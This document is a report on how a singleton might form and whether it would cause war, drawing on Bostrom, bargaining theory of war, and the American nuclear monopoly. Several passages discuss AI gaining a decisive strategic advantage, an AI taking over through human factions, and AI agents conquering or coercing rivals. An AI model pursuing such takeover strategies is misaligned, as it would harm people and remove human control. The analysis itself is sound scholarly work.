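# The risk of war in forming a singleton: conquest, coercion, preventive attack and consent

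## What a singleton is and how one could form

A singleton is a hypothetical world order with one decision-making agency at the top and nobody able to remove it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). Writers on the long-run future have used it since, mostly when discussing artificial intelligence (AI), which might put one country or company far enough ahead to rule the rest. No singleton has ever existed. The world has about two hundred states, several of them hold nuclear weapons, and few would accept permanent subordination without resisting. States that expected a singleton to form might therefore fight to prevent it, and the leader (the state, coalition or group that is ahead) might fight to complete it.

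### Bostrom's definition

The word comes from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. Bostrom applied it to any world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Preventing threats is the more demanding requirement. A body that taxed the whole planet but could fall to one rebellious province would not be a singleton. A world government on Earth would also fail to qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach.

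Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could also be one if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Other examples have no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count the values and everyone who held them as one "agency" in a broad sense. A moral code could also form a singleton if its rules included favouring fellow followers. Once enough people followed it and could check on each other, outsiders would find it in their interest to join, and the code would spread until it coordinated the whole world.

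A conventional world government is only one kind of singleton. Bostrom also imagines a machine, perhaps one that nobody notices, that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise leaves people alone. A singleton could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. All the examples share the ability to solve global coordination problems.

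Many independent powers may be unable to solve those problems even if they all want to. Arms races are the clearest example, since they cost a great deal even when they do not end in war. Bostrom adds a scramble to colonise space that would use up resources everyone might have shared (a prediction he takes from the economist Robin Hanson), evolutionary competition that could drive life towards outcomes nobody values, and extreme inequality. Such inequality could arise, for example, if one state gained a decisive technological lead and used it to harm or dispossess the rest. This example is awkward because a state with such a lead might well form a singleton itself. Bostrom answers that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

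In the same note, Bostrom warns that creating a singleton could be costly and risky, especially if one nation or group tried to do it by force against opponents with significant power. He adds in parentheses that trying to prevent a singleton can also be costly and risky. This second risk deserves more weight than he gives it there, because a war that rivals start to stop a singleton kills people just as surely as a war of conquest.

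Bostrom also put forward the singleton hypothesis, which holds that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and thought it more likely true than not. The main evidence is a long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. The trend is a weak argument on its own, since the number of independent political units has never fallen to one, and Bostrom leaves the question open. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might help a singleton form, while widespread cryptography might hinder centralised kinds of singleton. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) observes that, until recently, most discussion of AI assumed a singleton, and contrasts this with a future in which many powerful AIs coexist.

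### The lead that would make one possible

Several routes to a singleton depend on a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's later definition of this is a lead, in technology and other respects, big enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted by the research group Forethought in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). Patell and Guest's stricter definition, in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), requires that the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers across every kind of power and sustain that position indefinitely.

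The usual example is the American monopoly on atomic weapons between 1945 and 1949, and it shows why the stricter definition matters. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), KatjaGrace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and rapidly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to the loss of a few more cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. Even if the first participant was right about 1945, the American advantage met the looser definition for a few years at most. It would have met the stricter one only if the United States had used it to stop anyone else from building a bomb.

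The same group argued over the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Sceptics pointed to the diseases the Spanish carried and the many local rebels who joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that local allies do not undermine the comparison, because an AI taking over might also work through human factions, and the result might look like a world war among people until it was over.

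The holder of this kind of advantage could choose not to use it. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give anyone such an advantage, because the holder would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. They add that rivals may act out of fear of such an advantage even if it is technically impossible.

### The routes

The most direct route is conquest, in which the leader defeats its rivals and takes what they have. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that models AI agents competing for power, argues that strong agents do not already do this to weak ones because conquest takes many resources and destroys much of what it seizes, such as people's skill and cooperation, which are often worth more than their land. Advanced AI could weaken both obstacles. A much stronger agent could win using few resources, and software that can copy itself could put captured computers to work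 at once. Each victory would then provide resources for the next. To counter this, weaker parties could band together to punish aggressors, or rig their own systems to become useless if captured.

Coercion gets compliance by threatening harm, without first defeating anyone. A leader able to disable its rivals' power grids, for instance, might demand that they close their AI laboratories. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the idea that a country with superintelligence could forcibly stop every other AI programme. It also quotes a softer bargain in which rivals accept limits on the technology in return for non-interference and a share of the benefits. *Paths to singleton* describes a bargain between two AI agents. If the weaker agent held 30% of their combined resources, the stronger might rewrite its own goals to spend up to 30% of the total on what the weaker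 one wanted. Surrender on those terms could leave both better off than fighting, but only if the stronger agent really rewrites its goals and the weaker one can check that it has.

A leader might also start a preventive war because its lead will shrink if it waits. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* illustrates this with a country that has nuclear weapons and knows its rival will have them next year. It can either strike and win or accept a long stand-off. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike the Soviet Union in 1947. The essay calls this logic sound but the act monstrous. It adds that a country without the bomb, on hearing that its rival will soon have it, must either submit or gamble on destroying its rival's programme.

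Preventive war is easy to confuse with preemptive attack, which a state launches because it believes the enemy is about to strike. *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication* (Keller and Mitchell, 2020) gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai as a standard example of preemption, and Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, years before any Iraqi bomb could have existed, as one of prevention. Officials can make a preventive war seem more legitimate by calling it preemptive, because law and custom give some legitimacy to self-defence against an imminent attack. Keller and Mitchell describe how the Bush administration did this before invading Iraq in 2003, using the two words almost interchangeably. Fear of a future singleton is mainly a motive for preventive war, since the feared rival may have no plan to attack anyone yet. It could quickly become a preemptive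 motive if each side came to believe that the other had decided to strike.

Outgrowing everyone else involves no attack at all. Economies have mostly grown exponentially, and if two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them never changes. Forethought argues that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks) could change this, because output could buy more AI and robot labour, which would produce more output, and so on. In its simple model output follows

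$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is the starting size of the economy and $k$ is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is $kY$, so the bigger economy always grows faster. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 units of output and the other with 40, and they do not trade. The formula sends the larger bloc to infinity at time $1/(60k)$, which physical limits would of course forbid. Nine-tenths of the way there, the larger bloc produces 600 units and the smaller 100. At 99% of the way the larger has about 98% of the total.

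A country with a quarter of world output cannot outgrow the other three-quarters if they trade among themselves, so a would-be leader first needs more than half. Forethought thinks a country could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that latecomers can copy what the leader had to invent. Stopping them would mean blocking sales, spies and hackers at once, against the commercial interests of the leader's own companies. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology at home. Claiming the resources of space could then make the lead permanent.

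For anyone worried about war, the main gap in this argument is that it sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force, as Forethought openly states. A leader can end up with nearly everything without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Rivals who tracked its growth would see that coming, and the export controls and secrecy that the plan requires would confirm their suspicions.

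The remaining route is consent. Bostrom thought that broad support for a singleton could grow gradually if global coordination problems became more pressing, and that a catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at even a limited world government, both came out of world wars, which suggests that such institutions may be hard to create without a catastrophe. A singleton based on shared values or a self-enforcing moral code could also form by consent, although a code that makes life steadily worse for those who refuse it is partly coercive.

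Real transitions would probably mix these routes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, and the actions it lists span most of the routes. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, manoeuvre them into compliance, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. The project itself could be a coalition that its members had joined freely, so a transition might rest on consent among the members and look like coercion to outsiders. Forethought expects that outsiders facing such a prospect might steal the AI system, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack.

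### What stands in the way

Deterrence is the main obstacle to forming a singleton by force. *Understanding Deterrence* defines it as discouraging states from taking unwanted actions, especially military aggression, and distinguishes two methods. In deterrence by denial, a defender persuades a potential attacker that it would fail, for example by heavily fortifying a border. In deterrence by punishment, the defender persuades it that retaliation would outweigh the gains of success, as when a nuclear power threatens to destroy an invader's cities.

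Threatening punishment deters an attack only if the victim would still be able to retaliate. For a nuclear power, this means having a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* treats missile submarines as the main guarantor of this capability because they are so hard to find. The U.S. Department of War acknowledges that a surprise attack might destroy American bombers and land-based missiles, but the enemy would still face submarines on patrol in unknown places. The strategist Thomas Schelling, whom CSIS quotes, argued that both sides have a reason to hurry if each can obliterate the other only by going first, but neither gains by haste if each can do it "no matter who strikes first". A decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival would have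 to include a way to overcome that rival's second strike, which is a large part of why Patell and Guest are doubtful.

### Getting there safely

Whether a singleton would be desirable and whether anyone could create one without a catastrophe are separate questions, though people often argue about both at once. Bostrom's main worry about desirability is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, with no neighbours left to invade, take in refugees or set a better example. In favour of a singleton, *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) raises the possibility that some level of technology almost certainly devastates civilisation unless the world has far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. A third question is whether a singleton would last. Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technologies might make one permanent, and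 *Paths to singleton* assumes that any singleton would last.

The rest of this report covers the transition from many world powers to one, and whether it could happen without catastrophic war. Whether a singleton would be desirable or stable matters here only where it affects someone's reasons to fight. For example, a rival has more to lose by waiting if it expects harsh treatment under the new order or expects that order to be permanent, because the leader may keep its promises of good treatment only until it is strong enough to break them.

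In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could take international relations from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have in the past resorted to preventive war. They see reasons to doubt that this would happen with superintelligence. Policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction, an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme, and the two front-runners, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Yet they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, particularly if it could see that the other's AI systems had begun to improve themselves at an accelerating rate. Of the reasons for doubt, policymakers'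 disbelief looks the least likely to last. The paper quotes President Trump announcing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader can say that without believing in superintelligence, but it suggests he thinks the prize is real.

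## Why a rival might fight rather than accept permanent subordination

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful settlement should leave both better off than fighting. If two states could foresee how a war between them would end, they could agree to that outcome at the start and avoid the deaths and expense. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats the failure of rational states to reach such a settlement as the central puzzle about war. The puzzle is especially sharp for a singleton, because a leader about to gain control of most of the world's resources has a great deal to offer a frightened rival and good reason to offer it.

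### The bargaining range

Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The general version has two states, A and B. A would win a war with probability $p$, and the war would cost them $c_A$ and $c_B$, measured as shares of the prize. War is then worth $p - c_A$ to A and $1 - p - c_B$ to B. If a peaceful deal gives A a share $x$, both prefer the deal to war when

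$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is $c_A + c_B$, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything, and it widens as war becomes more destructive. An unequal balance of power moves the range without closing it. A state with a 90% chance of winning should be able to get most of the prize without a war.

Supremacy seems indivisible, because nobody can hold half of it. Fearon allows that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but he doubts that many prizes are indivisible, since states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a bargain. Suppose a war would give A the prize with probability 0.6. The two states could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the destruction of war. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw could refuse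 to honour the result.

### Two reasons bargaining fails

One reason is that each state has private information about its own forces and its will to fight. If two people dividing $100 each felt sure of winning a fight over it, and so each demanded at least $80, no split would satisfy both. They can't both be right, and they could find that out by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that states have reasons not to. A weak state gets better terms by seeming strong, while a strong one may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise. In 1904 Russia's leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's own chief of staff thought it had a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan could hardly correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win. Simply claiming to be strong would not have helped either, since a weak state would make the same claim. Convincing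 signals, such as mobilising troops, carry their own risk of war.

Advanced AI may make a rival's strength harder to judge. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney points out that satellites can count an adversary's weapons and measure its data centres, but they can't show which algorithms those data centres run, particularly once developers keep their best models to themselves.

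The other reason is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer some bargain to war, but one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it, and no authority above states can make it keep its word. Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information as an explanation for war and neglected this problem. In the standard models of war by miscalculation, perfect knowledge would always bring peace, because a satisfied state would rather make concessions, however large, than fight. He contrasts this with Britain in 1939, which moved towards war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Similarly, a rival might fight because it understands a leader's position perfectly.

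### When a shift in power is enough

Powell's main result is that a large, fast shift in power can cause war even when both sides know everything relevant. A simplified model based on his and Fearon's shows how.

Suppose the leader and the rival divide one unit of value each period, such as a year. A unit received next period is worth $d$ units now, where the discount factor $d$ is between 0 and 1. The whole stream is then worth $1 + d + d^2 + \dots = 1/(1-d)$, or 10 units if $d$ is 0.9. Multiplying every total by $(1-d)$ turns it into an average per period, so the whole stream is worth 1 and every other total is a share of it.

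If the rival fights now, it has probability $p$ of winning everything from then on, which is worth 1 to it, and otherwise gets nothing. Its losses from the war are $c$ on the same scale, so the expected value of fighting is $p - c$.

If the rival waits, the leader can give it at most the entire unit today. From the next period the leader is dominant and the rival gets a share $v$ each time. That adds up to $1 + dv/(1-d)$, and multiplying by $(1-d)$ gives $(1-d) + dv$. So the rival fights, even when the leader offers it everything today, if

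$$p - c > (1-d) + dv$$

If $d = 0.9$, $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$, fighting is worth 0.3 and waiting is worth $0.1 + 0.9v$. The rival therefore fights if $v$ is below $0.2/0.9$, or about 0.22. The generous offer today does little to change this, because today accounts for only a tenth of what is at stake.

The leader cannot credibly promise the rival 30% for ever, even though both would gain from the deal. The rival would get $0.1 + 0.27 = 0.37$, which beats the 0.3 it expects from war, and the leader would keep 0.63, when war would bring it 0.5 minus its own losses from fighting. But by the next period the rival's chance of winning a war has dropped to, say, 0.1, so fighting would be worth $0.1 - 0.2$, which is negative. The rival would then accept any share, and the leader could cut the promised 30% to zero without provoking a war. The rival can foresee this before the shift. The leader would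 have reason to keep a promise of 22% only if the rival could still get that much by fighting, which would require a 42% chance of winning after the leader had supposedly become dominant.

A leader might choose to be generous, and a rival that expects this can assign a higher $v$. But a promise of generosity gives the rival no further reason to raise $v$ unless the leader would be penalized for breaking it. A penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a country whose wealth and power AI has multiplied, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A later section covers their suggestions for making such promises credible.

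Fearon points out that a declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". It also has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself now to fight at any cost should the leader later offer it too little, the leader would have to keep treating it well, and the declining state would have no reason to fight today.

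### How fast, and at what cost

Powell's general condition is that war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives as much as it could secure by fighting. In the example, if war would also reduce the leader's payoff by 0.2, each side can secure 0.3 now, which leaves a surplus of 0.4. Dominance lets the leader secure everything from the next period on, which is worth 0.9 today. The leader's gain of 0.6 exceeds the surplus.

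The speed of the rival's decline in power matters as much as its size. Suppose the rival's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to zero in stages, through 0.43, 0.35 and 0.26, instead of all at once. After the first stage the rival could still get $0.43 - 0.2 = 0.23$ by fighting, so the leader would have to leave it at least that much. Waiting is then worth up to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.23 = 0.307$, slightly more than the 0.3 from fighting now. The same holds at every later stage, so the rival never has a good enough reason to fight, even though it ends up just as subordinate. A reader replying to Delaney expects AI to work something like this, with its military uses growing gradually while it appears mostly as a harmless commercial product. The slow economic divergence that Forethought describes would also fit, unless rivals foresee a sudden collapse in their position.

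Concessions can cause this kind of collapse. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands to Stalin, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. In a later model of Fearon's that Powell discusses, a state giving up territory piece by piece never fights if each piece changes the military odds only slightly, but fighting can break out when one piece, such as a mountain pass, changes them abruptly. If a leader demanded a rival's best AI chips, handing them over might also change the odds abruptly.

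The losses from war also matter. With $d$ kept at 0.9 and $p$ at 0.5, the table shows how bad subordination would have to be before the rival preferred to fight.

| Cost of war to the rival ($c$) | Rival fights if its later share ($v$) is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 |
| 1.3 | −1 |

When the cost of war is above 0.4 and $v$ is at least zero, the rival never fights. It takes what the leader offers today and submits. This is the model's version of nuclear deterrence, and it works against the weaker side, because a rival that would be ruined by any war may have to let a singleton form. A leader that would also be ruined has the same reason to avoid war, so a rival that can still threaten that ruin after the shift has a way to defend its share.

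The bottom rows cover outcomes that are worse for the rival than losing everything in dispute. If the rival expects the new order to destroy its state or kill its people, $v$ is negative, and even a terrible war can seem less bad than waiting. With $v = -1$, waiting is worth $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$. A war with $c = 1.2$ does the rival more harm than the whole prize is worth, but its overall value is $-0.7$, so the rival fights. Whether deterrence works can therefore depend on what the rival believes about life under the singleton.

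### Doubt about whether dominance will come

So far the rival has known for certain that dominance is on its way. Suppose instead that it arrives with probability $q$ and leaves the rival nothing, and that otherwise the rival keeps half of everything. Its expected share is $0.5(1-q)$, and with the original numbers it fights if

$$0.3 > 0.1 + 0.45(1-q)$$

which means $q$ must be above about 0.56. If the leader offers only half of today's unit, the threshold falls to about 0.44.

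A rival may fall short of the 0.56 threshold even if it thinks each part of the threat is likely. Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt: that AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage to threaten other countries' survival. A rival 80% sure of each step, given the ones before, would put all three together at about 51%, and would wait. Delaney thinks a country that alone develops superintelligence has a better than even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. A reader who had studied the same question put the chance below 10%, because undermining nuclear retaliation is so hard. Governments may judge the odds differently, but one that shared the second estimate would be far below the threshold. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced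 Artificial Intelligence*, consider a preventive war improbable in absolute terms.

A rival that fears destruction may fight even when it thinks dominance is unlikely. Suppose it values its own destruction at −10 and a war at −1.2, and believes that dominance would bring its destruction. A 13% chance of dominance would then be enough to make it fight. This holds only if the war is much less bad than the defeat it is meant to prevent. A full nuclear exchange might bring about much of the destruction the rival fears, and if it valued the war closer to −10, waiting would be the better choice.

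The rival may also doubt what the leader is doing now. In the model above, power shifts on its own, as it might through economic growth, but states often gain power by deciding to build weapons. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, asked how that decision changes the argument. If the rival can see the programme and would attack to stop it, the leader does better not to start, because it would pay for the programme and get a war. If the rival would lose too much by fighting, the leader goes ahead and the rival gives way, so this case doesn't lead to war either.

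The danger of war returns if the leader can arm in secret, because it may hope to finish before anyone reacts. The rival cannot tell an innocent leader from one that is hiding a programme. If the rival never attacked on suspicion, every leader would be tempted to arm. It must therefore be willing to attack on suspicion, and some attacks will hit states that were building nothing. Debs and Monteiro give the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. In the worked example, a rival that attacked as soon as it thought the probability of a hidden programme was above 56% would be mistaken up to 44% of the time, even if its estimates were perfectly calibrated.

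Delaney thinks that better shared knowledge of AI capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war, but he recognises that it could also backfire. A rival that puts $q$ at 0.3 waits, but if inspectors then show that the true figure is 0.8, it has a reason to attack. In Debs and Monteiro's argument, openness prevents war because the leader knows that others are watching and decides not to start building. If private companies are building the technology for commercial reasons, their government may be unable or unwilling to stop them, and openness will only give the rival a clearer view of what is coming.

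### Fear of being struck first

A rival that has reason to attack also gives the leader a reason to attack it first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this fear could reinforce itself. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both might prefer that the burglar just leave, but the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is, and so on. Schelling tried to work out whether two perfectly rational players could fall victim to a "multiplier" effect, in which such fears increase a small initial chance of attack.

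A little suspicion might be enough to make a side strike first. Suppose each side wins with probability 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.35 if it is struck, war lowers each side's payoff by 0.2, and peace is worth 0.5 to each. Striking first is worth 0.45, so neither side wants a war. But if one side believes the other will strike with probability $a$, waiting is worth $0.5(1-a) + 0.15a$, which falls below 0.45 once $a$ exceeds one in seven. The other side can make the same calculation, and it knows that its opponent can too.

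Scholars dispute whether rational states would follow this path. Fearon thinks two governments that both prefer peace should be able to avoid war by talking if fear is the only problem. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games that stay completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage, and identified four general conditions that guarantee this stability. Fearon cites the paper as evidence against a spiral of fear between rational adversaries.

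Fearon does accept a simpler danger, the advantage of striking first, which he illustrates with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate. In the bargaining model, no peaceful deal can hold if the difference that striking first makes to a state's chance of winning exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. In the example above, the difference is 0.3 and the costs add up to 0.4, so peace can hold. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often large enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders thought it was very large in 1914, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it mostly makes other causes of war more dangerous by narrowing the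 range of workable deals.

A bid for a singleton could make war more likely by increasing each side's fear of a surprise attack. Talking can calm a householder and a burglar who each fear the other will shoot, if both would rather avoid a fight. It helps much less if the rival calculates that it would gain by attacking, because the leader then has good reason to be afraid and little reason to trust the rival's reassurances. Powell treats the advantage of striking first and shifts in power as one problem, because a state that passes up the chance to strike first hands that chance to its opponent, which is itself a sudden shift in power.

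War could also start without either side choosing it. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) argues that the risk of accidental war rises in a crisis because forces go on alert and people expect the worst, which makes a false alarm or a panicked decision more likely. The formulas above leave out this risk. A rival might calculate that it should wait and still end up in a war because both sides had prepared for one.

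### How well the assumptions hold

The model treats each state as a single actor with one set of interests. But leaders who gain from a war while others die in it may fight when their country would not. Powell shows that this can happen even when the leaders bear their share of the war's harm. Suppose a ruling faction takes 80% of its state's resources while in power and 20% once out of it. It has a 90% chance of staying in power if it wins a war but only 40% if it settles. Each side is equally likely to win the war, which would destroy a tenth of the prize. In Powell's model, the faction would then need about 76% of the prize to keep the peace, while the other state would give up no more than 55%. They fight, although a deal would have left both countries better off. A government that expects to fall if it accepts subordination could have an even stronger incentive to fight.

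It may also be unclear whether the leader is a company or a state. American companies are developing the most advanced AI, and Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival could attack the United States over a company's AI that the US government neither ordered nor controls.

Peace can also be expensive to maintain, which is another fact the simplified account leaves out. A rival might be able to hold the leader off, but only by spending enormous sums on defence every year. Powell finds that this can cause a war even without a shift in power, if fighting once would cost less than deterring the enemy for ever. He quotes Eisenhower worrying in 1953 that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. If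 the leader's technology kept improving, a rival trying to match it could have to spend more each year.

The assumption that a war settles a dispute permanently is harder to defend. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the usual theory explains why a shift in power starts a war but not how fighting solves the problem. They model war as a sequence of battles rather than a single random draw. Their objection matters here because a rival trying to stop a singleton would be more likely to bomb or sabotage the leader's data centres, chip factories or power plants than to conquer the leader, which might then rebuild them.

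In the worked example, suppose a successful strike only restores the old position, in which the rival gets half, and a failed one leaves it with nothing. With $c = 0.2$ and the leader offering everything today, the strike is worth making only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time, because $0.5 \times 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.1$, exactly what the rival gets by giving in. If the strike is instead certain to work but only delays the leader, the delay must last at least nine periods to make the strike worthwhile. The rival could strike again when the delay ran out, but it would lose another $c$, and the leader would have had time to move its programme somewhere safer. A rival with no reliable way to stop the leader for long therefore has much less reason to attack than the simple model suggests, even if it greatly fears subordination.

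The model also takes the leader's future power as given. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't reduce its expected power to avoid the commitment problem. States have created demilitarised zones and given up weapons programmes for this reason. Fearon makes a similar point about older European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains. A leader in AI could likewise share its technology or slow down. To satisfy the rival in the worked example, though, the leader would have to leave the rival about a 42% chance of winning a later war, which would mean the leader had not formed a singleton.

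## When states have attacked rising rivals and when they have held back

Power shifts between states all the time, and most of these shifts pass without war, as the bargaining model predicts. The model is hard to test against history because great wars are rare and differ in many ways, and the attacks that governments considered and rejected often come to light only decades later.

### Declining powers and great wars

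The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that wars among all the great powers usually begin when a militarily strong state expects a deep and irreversible decline. If there are several great powers, the declining state needs to be much stronger than each of the others, since attacking one may bring in the rest. It may attack a sole rival even when it is no stronger than that rival. On this view, a race for supremacy between two countries is more dangerous than a race among five.

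Copeland's central case is Germany in 1914, which had the strongest army in Europe but saw Russia's population, railways and army growing. That spring, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned the foreign minister that Russia would finish rearming within two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it could still hope to win. Copeland concludes that German leaders wanted a great war and steered the July crisis towards it. Many historians also blame other powers, though few doubt that fear of Russia's growth influenced German leaders.

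Copeland mostly studies wars that happened, so he can't show how often declining powers accept their decline. Graham Allison tried to supply that figure in *Destined for War* (2017). He listed 16 cases from the past five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. Critics object mainly to the list. Joseph Nye pointed out that Britain, the dominant power of the mid-nineteenth century, let Prussia create a powerful German empire and then fought Germany in 1914, and asked whether that is one case or two. Historians also pay more attention to wars than to quiet transitions, so the list may leave out peaceful cases. If Allison missed 14 of them, the share ending in war would fall from 75% to 40%. Even if his 16 cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

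Allison counts a war whichever side started it, so not all 12 of his wars were preventive. Germany was rising by most measures when it started the war in 1939, although Copeland argues that its leaders feared the Soviet Union would overtake it. All 12 wars began before nuclear weapons existed. The two cases since 1945, the Cold War and Germany's rise within Europe after reunification, did not lead to war between the powers concerned.

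Of the 12, Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 looks the most like a rival striking a leader. It shows that a government may attack despite poor odds if it expects them to get worse. Japan had a fraction of American industrial output, and an American embargo had cut off most of its oil. Its naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's size in 1941 to about 30% by 1944. Several of its leaders doubted they could win a long war, but they attacked in the hope that early victories would bring a negotiated peace.

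Measuring how much the fear of decline adds to the risk of war also requires counting the times when states had that fear and stayed at peace. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, ran a general statistical test of this kind. He defined the preventive motive in measurable terms, checked how often it was present when states fought, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. He found that the motive was common but had no consistent effect.

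This result counts against any claim that decline usually leads to war. It counts less against the bargaining argument, which concerns only large, fast shifts, because an average dominated by slow shifts could easily hide the effect of a few fast ones. Leaders' expectations are also hard to measure, and measurement errors would tend to hide a real effect.

Levy (2011), in *Preventive War: Concept and Propositions*, proposes that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack if it takes the rising state across an important military threshold. His clearest example is the acquisition of nuclear weapons. If he is right, the most useful evidence should come from cases where one state was about to get nuclear weapons and another could still try to stop it.

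### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. No other modern state has come so close to being able to impose an order on the whole world, and some prominent people wanted the United States to try.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell came nearest to proposing a singleton by force. From late 1945 he argued that the United States should lead a confederation with a monopoly on atomic weapons, press the Soviet Union to join, and be prepared to fight if it refused. He thought the threat would probably be enough. If it was not, he preferred a war while only one side had the bomb to a later war in which both did. In a private letter of 1948 he accepted that the Soviet army might overrun Western Europe, but still thought the war would be worth fighting if it led to world government.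 The US government's own proposal for international control of atomic weapons, the Baruch Plan of 1946, did not threaten war if the Soviet Union refused.

Others wanted mainly to stop a Soviet bomb or a Soviet advance. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador in 1948 that the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze their cities. John von Neumann was still pressing for an attack in 1950. His obituary in *Life* quoted him as saying that if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

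Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, shows that similar ideas were common among senior officers. Admiral Ralph Ofstie recommended a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy who builds a force meant to destroy the United States has already committed an act of war, so destroying that force first is self-defence. A board that studied the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini made a similar case in its final report. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent this report to President Truman, they bracketed the paragraphs on striking first so that he would consider them carefully. They told him the decision was political and belonged to him.

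The stockpile was much smaller than these proposals might suggest. The table compares figures the Department of Energy released in 1993 with Gartner's higher figures in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

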